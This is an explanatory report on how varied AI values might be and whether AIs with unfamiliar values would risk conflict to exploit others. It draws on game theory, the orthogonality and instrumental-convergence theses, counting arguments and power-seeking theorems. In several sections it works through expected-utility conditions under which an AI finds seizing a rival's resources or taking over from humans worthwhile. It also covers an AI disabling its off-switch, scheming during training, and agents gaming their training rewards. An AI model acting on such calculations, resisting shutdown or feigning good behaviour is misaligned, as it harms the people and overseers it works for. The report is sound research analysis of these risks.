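# How diverse AI values could be, and whether AIs with unfamiliar values would risk conflict to exploit others

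## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, including long-term planning. What such systems would want is an open question. Their goals might resemble human ones, since humans build them and train them largely on human writing, or they might include things no human has ever cared about. This matters to people who study conflict between AI systems because an agent's goals affect whether it would rather bargain with others or try to take what they have.

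Suppose two AIs, A and B, run in the same data centre and divide its 100 units of computing capacity equally. They work on unrelated projects, and each could use more than its 50 units. A then finds a method that might let it lock B out and take B's half. If the attempt succeeds, A holds almost all the capacity. If it fails, B locks A out instead. Either way, some of the hardware is probably ruined.

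How wide is the range of values A might have? Would an A with unfamiliar values risk conflict for what it could take from B? Answering one question does not answer the other. A could have values that no human shares and still prefer to live peacefully with its 50 units. Familiar values don't guarantee peace either, since humans have tried to seize their neighbours' property throughout history.

In this report, an agent's values are the things it tries to bring about for their own sake, together with its attitudes to risk, delay and other agents' gains. Having values in this sense doesn't imply being conscious, since A may feel nothing and still act reliably and with some ingenuity to complete its project. A probably values computing capacity only as a means to something else. But computing capacity is useful for a great many goals, so two AIs with unrelated ultimate goals can still end up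 competing for the same machines.

### Exploitation, conflict and cost

Exploitation means using force, threats, deceit or hard demands to gain more than free exchange would give, at another's expense. Conflict means fighting, sabotage or carried-out threats that destroy something of value. The two often occur together but can occur separately.

Suppose A and B each control 50 units, and A threatens to wreck B's machines unless B hands over 20 units. B hands them over, leaving A with 70 and B with 30. A has exploited B, and every machine still works. Deceit can involve even less open conflict, since B may never learn that it lost anything. Suppose instead that A and B each announce that they will accept no less than 70 units, and each sabotages the other rather than back down. When they stop, 40 units still run and each AI controls 20, so the conflict has left both worse off. An aggressive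 agent that expects its victims to give in may therefore expect very little conflict.

Conflict can also leave one side richer than before and still be wasteful. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls a conflict costly when there is some outcome that all the agents involved prefer to the one they got. Suppose A's seizure succeeds but the struggle destroys 20 units, leaving A with 80 and B with none. A has gained 30 units on the original division, but a 90 to 10 split without fighting would have been better for both, so the conflict was costly even for A. Powell (2006), writing about wars between states, makes the general point that fighting usually destroys resources, so there are usually divisions of the undamaged total that would have given each side more than it has afterwards.

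That judgement is made *ex post*, once the outcome is known, whereas a decision has to be made *ex ante*, on what the agent believes beforehand. The two can differ without anyone having made a mistake. A person who insures a house that never burns down has paid for nothing ex post, but buying the policy was still sensible. Similarly, an attack can be a good bet for the attacker when it is made, even if it turns out to be a waste for everyone.

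### When an attempt is worth making

The usual way to model a choice of this kind is expected utility. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the agent gives it. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that an attempt at exploitation succeeds. A does better, ex ante, by making the attempt if

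p·u(win) + (1 − p)·u(lose) > u(peace)

where "win" and "lose" mean that the attempt succeeds or fails, and "peace" is what A gets by leaving B alone.

A ends up with 80 units of capacity if the seizure succeeds, none if it fails, and 50 if it doesn't try. If A values every unit equally, an attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth 40 units, so A should leave B alone. At a 70% chance, the attempt is worth 56 units, so A should try. The break-even probability for this agent in this situation is 50/80, or 62.5%.

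By the same arithmetic, a threat can be worth making even when a fight is not. If a fight would ruin 60 of the 100 units and leave the winner with the other 40, A would not start one even if it were certain to win, because it would have 50 without fighting. But suppose A can bind itself to fight unless B hands over 20 units. If B yields, A has 70. If B refuses, they fight at even odds and A can expect 20. If p is the probability A assigns to B yielding, the threat is worth making when p·70 + (1 − p)·20 exceeds 50, which is when p is above 60%. B has a reason to yield, because it would keep 30 units and could expect only 20 from fighting. But it also has a reason to resolve beforehand never to yield, because an agent known to yield invites further demands. If B has made that resolution and A makes the threat without knowing about it, they end up in a fight that neither thought worthwhile.

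A's values determine the utilities in the comparison. Suppose the original seizure still has even odds, and only what A wants changes. If 40 units are enough to complete everything A cares about, then winning adds nothing to the 50 it already has, and no odds would justify the risk. If A's project is worthless with fewer than 75 units, then peace is as bad as defeat, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile (assuming that B does nothing worse to a defeated A than lock it out).

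The probability *p* is A's estimate, based on how strong each side is and what A knows about B's defences and temper, so B can change it by bluffing or hiding a weakness. Institutions matter too. If the operator of the data centre shuts down any program it catches interfering with another, success becomes less likely and failure worse. Similarly, Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, notes that organised violence is dangerous inside a well-ordered state because the government is likely to retaliate, whereas no agency can credibly threaten to punish the use of force between states.

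The peace term reflects both how many units A keeps under peace and how much those units matter to A. The number of units depends on the terms B offers and on whether B will honour them, while how much they matter depends on A's values.

Shulman (2010) makes an early version of this comparison for AI in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, which concerns powerful AIs that are indifferent to humans. Shulman proposes that the likelihood of aggression depends on how the utility an AI expects from cooperation compares with what it expects from successful aggression and from failure. An AI that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity would then be less dangerous, because it is less likely to win and has less reason to prefer conflict to cooperation. More recently, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes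 the choice in terms of control, where an AI can either let humans shut it down or disable its off-switch and seize resources.

Fearon's article is largely about why this comparison is not enough to predict fighting. Historians often explain a war by showing that its leaders saw it as a costly but worthwhile gamble. Fearon argues that this does not by itself explain the war, because the other side could have offered something better than the gamble. In the earlier example, A has a 70% chance of a successful seizure. A expects 56 units from the attempt and B, if it also values every unit equally, expects 24. Any peaceful division that gives A between 56 and 76 units is better for both of them than fighting. So when the inequality holds, A has a reason to reject the 50–50 split, but whether it attacks depends on why B does not offer it, say, 65 units.

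If B offers 65 because it knows what A could do otherwise, A has gained 15 units through an implied threat. The deal avoids conflict by letting A exploit B, so the absence of fighting doesn't show that B is faring well.

### Where the question comes from

The distinction between conflict that AIs would regret and conflict that they would not comes from Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022). They wrote *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of essays, for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with large-scale future suffering. They wanted to know whether technical research aimed specifically at conflict would add anything to work on making AIs capable and making them try to do what their overseers want. Such research would add little if capable AIs always avoided destructive conflict by themselves.

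The essays describe two ways in which AIs might fail to avoid conflict. The AIs might not consider the conflict harmful to their own interests, in which case there is no other outcome that all of them would prefer. Or they might consider it harmful and still be unable to avoid it, despite being capable enough to start it. The essays use human interests to decide which conflicts are worth preventing, and so focus on wars that destroy resources that could have gone to things humans value. Such a war would probably harm the AIs' interests too, but it might not. An AI that doesn't care about cities or forests could fight a war that ruins them and lose very little by its own values.

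Clifton's essay describes two kinds of agent that do not see conflict as a loss. One is purely spiteful and acts as if it aimed to minimise another agent's utility. The other is so unforgiving that it would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except its favourite. Clifton thinks both are quite unlikely. They matter more as extreme cases in a range, where milder spite or a taste for risk leaves an agent with fewer peaceful outcomes that it prefers to conflict.

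Fearon's article also briefly mentions this possibility, saying that war is inefficient ex post unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake. It is reasonable to set that exception aside for states, but harder to justify doing so for agents whose values are uncertain.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) raised the question in roughly its present form a year later. The post replies to people who were confident that advanced AIs would reason their way out of conflict. DiGiovanni does not expect very aggressive demands to be the norm. They are risky, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, and evolution tends to favour creatures that care about fairness for its own sake. But because "mindspace is large", DiGiovanni argues, nobody can be very confident that AIs with different values would find the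 risks of conflict greater than the expected gains from exploiting others.

This is only an argument against confidence, and it includes no estimate of how many AIs would take the gamble. We also can't tell from the size of the space of possible minds which part of it AI developers are likely to reach.

### Two answers that are too quick

One view is that smart agents would avoid war. Clifton and his co-authors mention a strong form of this view, which Allan Dafoe calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. The argument is that conflict wastes resources, so intelligent agents will notice the waste, make a deal to avoid it, and share what they save.

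But the waste is certain only in hindsight. When A made its threat, it judged B more than 60% likely to yield, and on that estimate the threat was the better choice. B refused, and they fought. Both would have preferred the original 50–50 split to what they got, even though A may have reasoned well. Better reasoning might have given A a better estimate, but B may have had good reasons to hide its intentions, and two agents can each commit to a demand before learning what the other has committed to. AIs might also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they become good at preventing one, for example by proving to each other what they intend.

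The optimists may still be right about the outcome. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to the argument that they must. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni's guide to preventing suffering on an enormous scale, similarly says that AIs would have an incentive to avoid a conflict that leaves all of them worse off, but that the known causes of conflict between rational humans would also apply to AIs insofar as they behave like rational actors in game theory.

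Alien values do not in themselves make attacking more or less attractive than peace, so the opposite answer, that agents with such values would attack, also has a gap. An attack becomes more attractive only if A's values make winning much better than peace, or losing not much worse than peace, and many strange values do neither. The A that needs only 40 units might want them for a purpose no human could understand, but it would still have no reason to attack if peace gave it 50. Even an A that wants everything has to account for opponents who refuse unfair demands, and for the possibility that a deal would get it more than a fight.

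To be convincing, the pessimistic answer needs evidence about how often AI training produces values like those of the A that needs 75 units, and how likely such an AI would be to succeed. Clifton and colleagues expect most of the real disagreement to be about the likelihood and scale of different conflicts, since hardly anyone denies that such conflicts are logically possible.

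## Arguments about how far AI values are constrained

It may be possible to build an AI that wants only to count grains of sand. That doesn't make it likely that a company will build one, and if one did, it might not last long among AIs with more useful goals. People who argue about how alien AI values could be often confuse what is possible with what is likely or what would survive. Philosophers can settle a good deal about what is possible without knowing how AI works. But we can't say what is likely without knowing how developers make AI systems, or what would survive without knowing what those systems compete for and under what conditions.

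### Which values are possible

The usual starting point is Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Even the comedian Benny Hill and the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who seem very different to us, have almost identical brains. An intelligent alien's mind might be far from both of theirs, but because evolution would have shaped the alien too, we could guess that it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only goal could be to calculate the digits of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

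Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. These skills are useful for any end. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes an illustration of this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If a system can work out how many paperclips would result from each action open to it, someone could turn it into an agent that seeks paperclips by making it always take the action that results in the most. The same method works for grains of sand or human welfare.

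Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could know everything about right and wrong and not care. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

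Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and some of them expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover these truths and act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AIs will come to agree about them. This also requires the AI to be a moral agent, one that recognises these truths and is moved by them.

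Bostrom replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an AI might lack whatever faculty lets a fully rational being grasp moral truths, and critics could call it irrational for that, but it could still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

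A related objection appeals to experience. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung 2024) describes the intuition that smarter people should be better at moral reasoning, as they are at other reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* opens with Aaronson's view that anyone who accepts a practical version of the thesis must stop seeing education as a way to make people morally better.

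But Aaronson's scientists were all human, and education may improve people by working on sympathies that nearly all of them already have. If so, it would do nothing for a mind without those sympathies. The thesis is also compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and good values, since it only requires that exceptions are possible. Dung likewise argues that the appeal to moral reasoning rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for intelligence and goals to be independent.

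Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have a different worry. They think the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass humans refers to general intelligence, which presumably includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The claim that an intelligent AI could have any goal refers only to skill at finding means to ends. An AI with the more general ability might think about paperclips and decide that they don't matter. Häggström (2021) tries to answer this worry in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and concludes that the argument for risk survives. One reason to agree is that a paperclip-maker would have to judge any new goal by some standard, and by its present standard, giving up paperclips is a bad idea because it leads to fewer paperclips. Bostrom expects most agents to protect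 their final goals for this reason.

The orthogonality thesis survives these objections largely because it is such a weak claim. *Informal Safety Guarantees* notes that a species could work towards its own extinction, but we shouldn't expect natural selection to produce one. Even if moral realism is true, humans might not get an AI they like. The kind of AI described in *Against Coercion* would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to, so it could come into conflict with any humans whose values were mistaken.

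### Which values are likely

Many writers have used a counting argument to predict what goals an advanced AI will have. They argue that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so without a strong reason to think otherwise, an advanced AI will probably end up with one of the others. Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares reason in a somewhat similar way. The critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* describes their central thesis as the claim that training methods like today's would give AIs preferences very different from human ones, and that once those AIs were powerful enough, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they wanted.

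The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the version that drew the most detailed reply. It concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue something else. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to behave well until it is free. An AI that behaves well sincerely needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than sincere AIs that do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

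Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that the same reasoning would prove that machine learning doesn't work. They consider a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A vast number of rules give the right answer for all 992 pairs and nonsense for the rest. Among the rules that fit those 992 pairs, the proportion that also get even half of the unseen pairs right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. If counting rules were a good way to predict what a network learns, this one would almost certainly learn a useless rule. In practice, networks trained on this problem learn to add pairs they have never seen.

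Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made bad networks by rewarding them for failing on new data. These networks were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would get 50%. Their internal settings were often quite similar to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. So training somehow avoids a great many bad solutions close to its path.

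Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle and we draw a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, a "random goal" has no definite meaning until we say how it is chosen.

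Defenders of counting say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on their post, argues that a sensible count gives more weight to simple rules, because a simple rule leaves more of a program free to vary. On that count, we should expect networks to learn to add. But a system with an arbitrary goal may also be simple to specify, perhaps simpler than one with the goal of being helpful. Byrnes also argues that good performance in testing is weaker evidence about a system's goal than about whether it has learned addition. A network with a bad rule for addition gets new problems wrong, whereas a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out scheming.

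The objection about scheming is good, but it applies only once an AI already has a long-term goal, understands its situation and can deceive. It doesn't explain where the goal came from. Counting possible goals can't explain that either without an account of how training selects among them. Most ways of arranging car parts don't make a car, but car factories still make cars. *Counting arguments in AI safety* makes a similar point about animals, in its author's reply to a commenter. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably very few would produce anything with legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals.

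The commenter suggested that a randomly chosen superintelligent network might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. Starting from a network trained on text might raise that to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. The commenter offered these numbers, the first that came to mind, only as an illustration, but they show how little the odds for a random network matter compared with the effect of training. A bad argument for scheming also doesn't show that scheming is very unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the probability that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and an estimate that low requires positive evidence about what training favours. They offer some, such as a tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but treat it only briefly.

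The way large language models are trained gives a more direct reason to expect familiar values. They learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further on human judgements of their answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that such models pick up values and knowledge together, so the two are not independent in practice. If asked to plan an efficient paperclip factory, such a model would gather the relevant facts and write a sensible plan. Even if it knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, nothing in its training would make that seem a natural next step, except perhaps reading about Bostrom's example.

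This argument seems right for systems that mostly continue the patterns in human text. It is less reassuring about exploitation, because human writing is also full of fraud, conquest and hard bargaining, and a model could learn a willingness to cheat from it. The argument also weakens as training relies more on rewarding results, since a system can then learn methods that no human demonstrated.

Training on results does go wrong, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects some examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post describes a third agent, which had to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video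 game level, and which learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to go for the coin.

In each case the agent learned a goal close to the one its designers wanted. Keys are related to chests, so collecting keys is not a random draw from the space of all goals. Thorstad adds that these were very simple systems and that any current language model could explain why hoarding keys misses the point. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it said it would not, on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a model can describe good behaviour without being disposed to it, and the tests of current models discussed later are more informative. But if training usually produces goals slightly different from the intended ones, we need to know how much those small differences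 matter.

### When a small difference matters

Yudkowsky has argued that a future shaped by even a slightly wrong version of human values might lose nearly everything that would make it good. Carlsmith states a more general claim, which he calls value fragility: if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised very hard for one will usually be worth little to the other.

Extreme optimisation can expose disagreements between moral theories that most people would consider similar. For example, followers of one theory might aim for the greatest total happiness and followers of another for the highest average. In ordinary life they agree about most things, such as curing diseases. But with complete control of the future, the first group might fill the galaxy with as many moderately happy people as it can hold, while the second might keep a small population in bliss. Each group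 would find the other's future deeply disappointing.

Fragility depends on how hard the agents optimize, and it isn't clear that advanced AIs would optimize hard enough. Carlsmith suspects that the paperclip example makes fragility look more certain than it is. The paperclip-maker values every additional paperclip as much as the last, cares about the whole future without limit, and wants nothing else. An AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly odd idea of honesty would have none of these features by default. It might behave much like an AI with the right idea across a very wide range of situations.

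Fragility also affects whether an AI would choose to attack. If an AI could take over the world effortlessly, it might do so whether or not small differences in values mattered much. If the attempt might fail, the AI has to compare it with leaving humans in charge, and fragility can make the resulting future look bad to it. Suppose the AI rates a future under its own control at 100 and a failed attempt at zero. If it rates a future run by humans at 5, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 5%, but if it rates that future at 90, the chance must be above 90%.

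This assumes that the AI gets nothing of its own under peace. If it keeps some resources, as A keeps its 50 units in the data centre, it can use them to pursue its own values, even if it cares little for what everyone else is doing. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that gets 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources and wants galaxies only for the last 1%. Leaving such an AI a modest share would make peace very attractive to it, even if its values were fragile and completely alien.

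### Different goals, similar means

Agents with unrelated goals can still want the same things. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent can do more for its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has reasons to become smarter, improve its technology and acquire resources. For example, an AI that only wants to calculate pi would use more computers if it had them.

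Even an agent with a very limited goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to recount them and then check the count, becoming slightly more certain of success each time. It would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and could get the resources without giving anything up.

That condition matters for conflict. The 32-paperclip agent would take resources that nobody else wanted, but it wouldn't risk losing its paperclips in a fight, because checking them once more is worth almost nothing to it. Bostrom's argument is strongest for an agent without serious rivals, which could spread through an empty universe by building little more than one self-copying probe. Bostrom says that competition with agents of similar power complicates the argument in ways that nobody fully understands. For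 example, rivals may already hold everything within reach, so a latecomer could take nothing without a fight. An agent that needs partners might even make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it.

Some philosophers think that writers on AI risk draw stronger conclusions from the instrumental convergence thesis than it supports. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents get what they want from the claim that they would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The usual argument for catastrophe depends on the even stronger claim that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

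The best-known attempt to prove something of this kind is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, published in 2021. Their model has an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. V\* is the most reward it could collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. E is the average over the sets of rewards the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals it might have.

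Suppose an agent can either enter a room with several options or shut down for good. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favour entering the room over shutting down as favour the reverse. For example, an agent that gets 3 for shutting down and at most 2 anywhere else will shut down. But if we swap that 3 with the 1 assigned to a state in the room, the agent will enter the room. In this sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. They conjecture that agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

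Thorstad doubts that the theorem supports the conjecture. Power in this model is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad proposes a variation in which the single shutdown state becomes Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then make AIs safe just by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A sensible agent would surely regard all those states as much the same and wouldn't care how many there were. If so, it is hard to see why the number of states should matter when the alternative is shutting down.

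Thorstad also objects to the theorem's shuffling of values between outcomes. Someone who helps an old lady across the road rather than robbing her would behave differently if her values for the two outcomes were swapped, but we can't infer from this how likely she was to end up with the swapped values. The theorem likewise leaves out how an AI gets its values. Turner, too, has criticised careless counting, and says in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that the counting argument for scheming provides roughly no evidence. Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, adds that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with.

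These criticisms considerably weaken the idea that almost any goal leads to catastrophe, but they do less to weaken the idea that AIs with unrelated goals will often compete, because exploitation can happen on a much smaller scale. An AI that would never disempower humanity might still bluff a supplier or take a rival's idle machines. Thorstad's bank example can also support the opposing view. He refrains from robbing banks because he cares about the people it would hurt, and we don't know whether a given AI has any such concern.

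### Which values survive competition

If many AIs exist at once, the values that developers give them may not last. Many people fear that competition will leave only the drive to grow, since any AI that spends effort on something else falls behind. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that there is reason to doubt this, using an example from nature. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind of plankton has replaced the rest.

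Part of the explanation is that organisms have limited energy and can't be good at everything. Another part is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy does worse as it becomes more common. When one species spreads, others gain from specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to people banding together against someone trying to take over.

Millidge thinks competition also produced many of the values that people hope to preserve. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger helped people punish cheats, and curiosity helped them learn. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. Since other animals have drives like ours, and cooperation has evolved many times, a society of AIs might arrive at similar values.

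This would happen only under certain conditions. Millidge's list includes roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and enough memory for agents to build reputations. AIs might meet some of these conditions better than humans do, because they could share their thoughts directly or inspect each other's code. But power might be far from equal if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined. Gains from trade might also be smaller, since an AI that cared only about paperclips and one that cared only about staplers would have less to trade than two humans who each want many things.

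Several commenters on the talk thought that Millidge had shown less than it seemed. One pointed out that caring about a friend is different from finding friendship useful. We drop useful habits as soon as they stop being useful, as a child who asks her parents for lifts stops asking once she can drive. An AI that cooperated only because it was useful would betray its allies when it no longer was. Millidge accepted in the discussion that the cooperation needn't include humans. Another commenter found that worrying, given how humans have treated other species.

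Another weakness of the plankton example is that, although competition can maintain a great variety of strategies, all of them exist because they helped some organism reproduce. Future AIs could be just as varied in how they live and still have very similar ultimate goals.

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith asked whether good values could compete in the long run. He separates this question from destructive races that all sides would prefer to avoid, such as arms races, because better agreements might solve those. In many other contests, an agent with good values can copy its rival's strategy. Someone who wants to create happy lives can gather resources as ruthlessly as a paperclip-maker and behave differently only when it is time to use them.

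Copying doesn't work against what Carlsmith calls locusts, which want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. Suppose an AI could reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning up the one it was in. A locust would do it and might get ahead of the paperclip-maker, which would refuse because it wants to turn that galaxy into paperclips. Nobody could persuade the locust to agree to a slower race either, because it would be giving up what it values most. Good values can bring other handicaps, such as a refusal to lie or a need to protect vulnerable people.

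How serious this is depends partly on facts that nobody knows. If defending a galaxy is much easier than conquering one, slower agents could keep what they reached first. Millidge's coalitions might also contain a locust that was stronger than any one neighbour but weaker than all of them together. Wanting growth doesn't by itself make an agent want war, since a locust that expected to lose a war, or to come out of it smaller, could accept a border even though it would never agree to slow down inside it. Preventing locusts from arising at all might require a degree of control over everyone that Carlsmith also finds frightening.

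Both arguments concern competition in which nobody chooses the winners. For now, humans decide which AI systems to keep, copy or shut down, and a later section covers models of how those decisions might affect which systems survive.

### Strange goals and strange attitudes

Most of these arguments are about what an AI might want, such as paperclips or human welfare. But whether an agent would risk conflict to exploit someone depends at least as much on its attitudes to risk, delay and what happens to others, and these can be quite ordinary even if its goal is very strange.

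In the data centre example, A has 50 units of capacity and a 70% chance of seizing enough to have 80, but would be left with none if it failed. If A values every unit equally, it should try, whether it wants the capacity for calculating pi or for designing staplers. But if A wants to calculate pi and each additional unit matters less to it than the one before, so that its utility is the square root of its capacity, then the attempt has an expected utility of about 6.3, compared with about 7.1 for peace, and A should leave B alone.

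A's decision could also depend on its attitudes to delay and to B. If the struggle would stop A's work for ten years, an impatient A might not attack, while a patient one would wait for the larger share. An A that was pleased to see B do well would have less reason to attack than a spiteful A, which would count B's loss as a gain. This would be true even if both versions of A worked on the same digits of pi.

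The orthogonality thesis allows for AIs with unusual attitudes to risk as well as unusual goals. But evidence that AIs have unfamiliar goals is not evidence that they have unfamiliar attitudes to risk. AIs with very different goals could all be too cautious to attack anyone, and recklessness could be universal even among AIs that shared one ordinary goal.

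## Which preferences make a gamble on exploitation worthwhile

An attempt at exploitation is worthwhile when p·u(win) + (1 − p)·u(lose) > u(peace). Subtracting u(lose) from both sides and dividing by u(win) − u(lose), which is positive for any agent that would rather win than lose, gives the break-even probability:

p\* = (u(peace) − u(lose)) / (u(win) − u(lose))

The numerator is how much worse defeat would be than peace, and the denominator is how much worse defeat would be than victory. An agent that thinks its chance of victory is above p\* expects to do better by making the attempt. Doubling all three utilities, or adding 10 to each, leaves p\* unchanged, so p\* depends only on where peace falls between defeat and victory.

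Suppose an AI securely holds 0.2 of a region's computing capacity and a rival holds the other 0.8. The AI could fight to take everything. Fighting would destroy a tenth of the capacity, so the AI would end up with 0.9 if it won and nothing if it lost. The table gives p\* for five ways of valuing a holding of size x.

| How the AI values its holding | Peace | Win | Lose | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
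| Every unit equally (x) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Each unit less than the last (√x) | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Each unit more than the last (x²) | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 is all it can use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spitefully (x minus half the rival's holding) | −0.20 | 0.90 | −0.45 | 0.19 |

With a 30% chance of success, the first AI would attack and the second would not. The third would attack even with a 10% chance. The table doesn't depend on what the AI wants the capacity for, so how an agent values different amounts of a resource can matter more than what it wants the resource for. The agent's goal still has some influence because it affects how much of the resource the agent can use. Someone who wants to build one hospital runs out of uses for concrete sooner than someone who wants to build as many as possible.

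The spiteful AI is only slightly more willing to attack than the first one. Spite makes victory more attractive, since the rival ends up with nothing, but it also makes defeat worse, since a victorious rival holds 0.9. Even an AI that cared only about keeping its rival's holding small would have a p\* of 0.11. Spite is most dangerous when even the loser of a fight can do great harm. If a failed attack still did enough damage to leave the rival with only 0.4, the spiteful AI would find defeat no worse than peace, so its p\* would be zero, while the AI that values every unit equally would still need a 22% chance of winning.

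### Limited wants

Shulman suggested in 2010 that if developers can't make AIs robustly safe, they might still reduce the danger by building AIs whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. Such AIs are resource-satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies their goals almost completely. The fourth AI in the table is an extreme example, but partial satiation helps too. If the AI valued every unit equally up to 0.3 and had no use for more, its p\* would be 0.67.

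Some AIs might have preferences like this without anyone planning it. Shulman argues in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that a wide variety of goals lead to risk aversion over resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based mostly on Shulman's work, Salamon explains the reasoning using the example of AIs that want to make copies of a particular genome, up to some limit.

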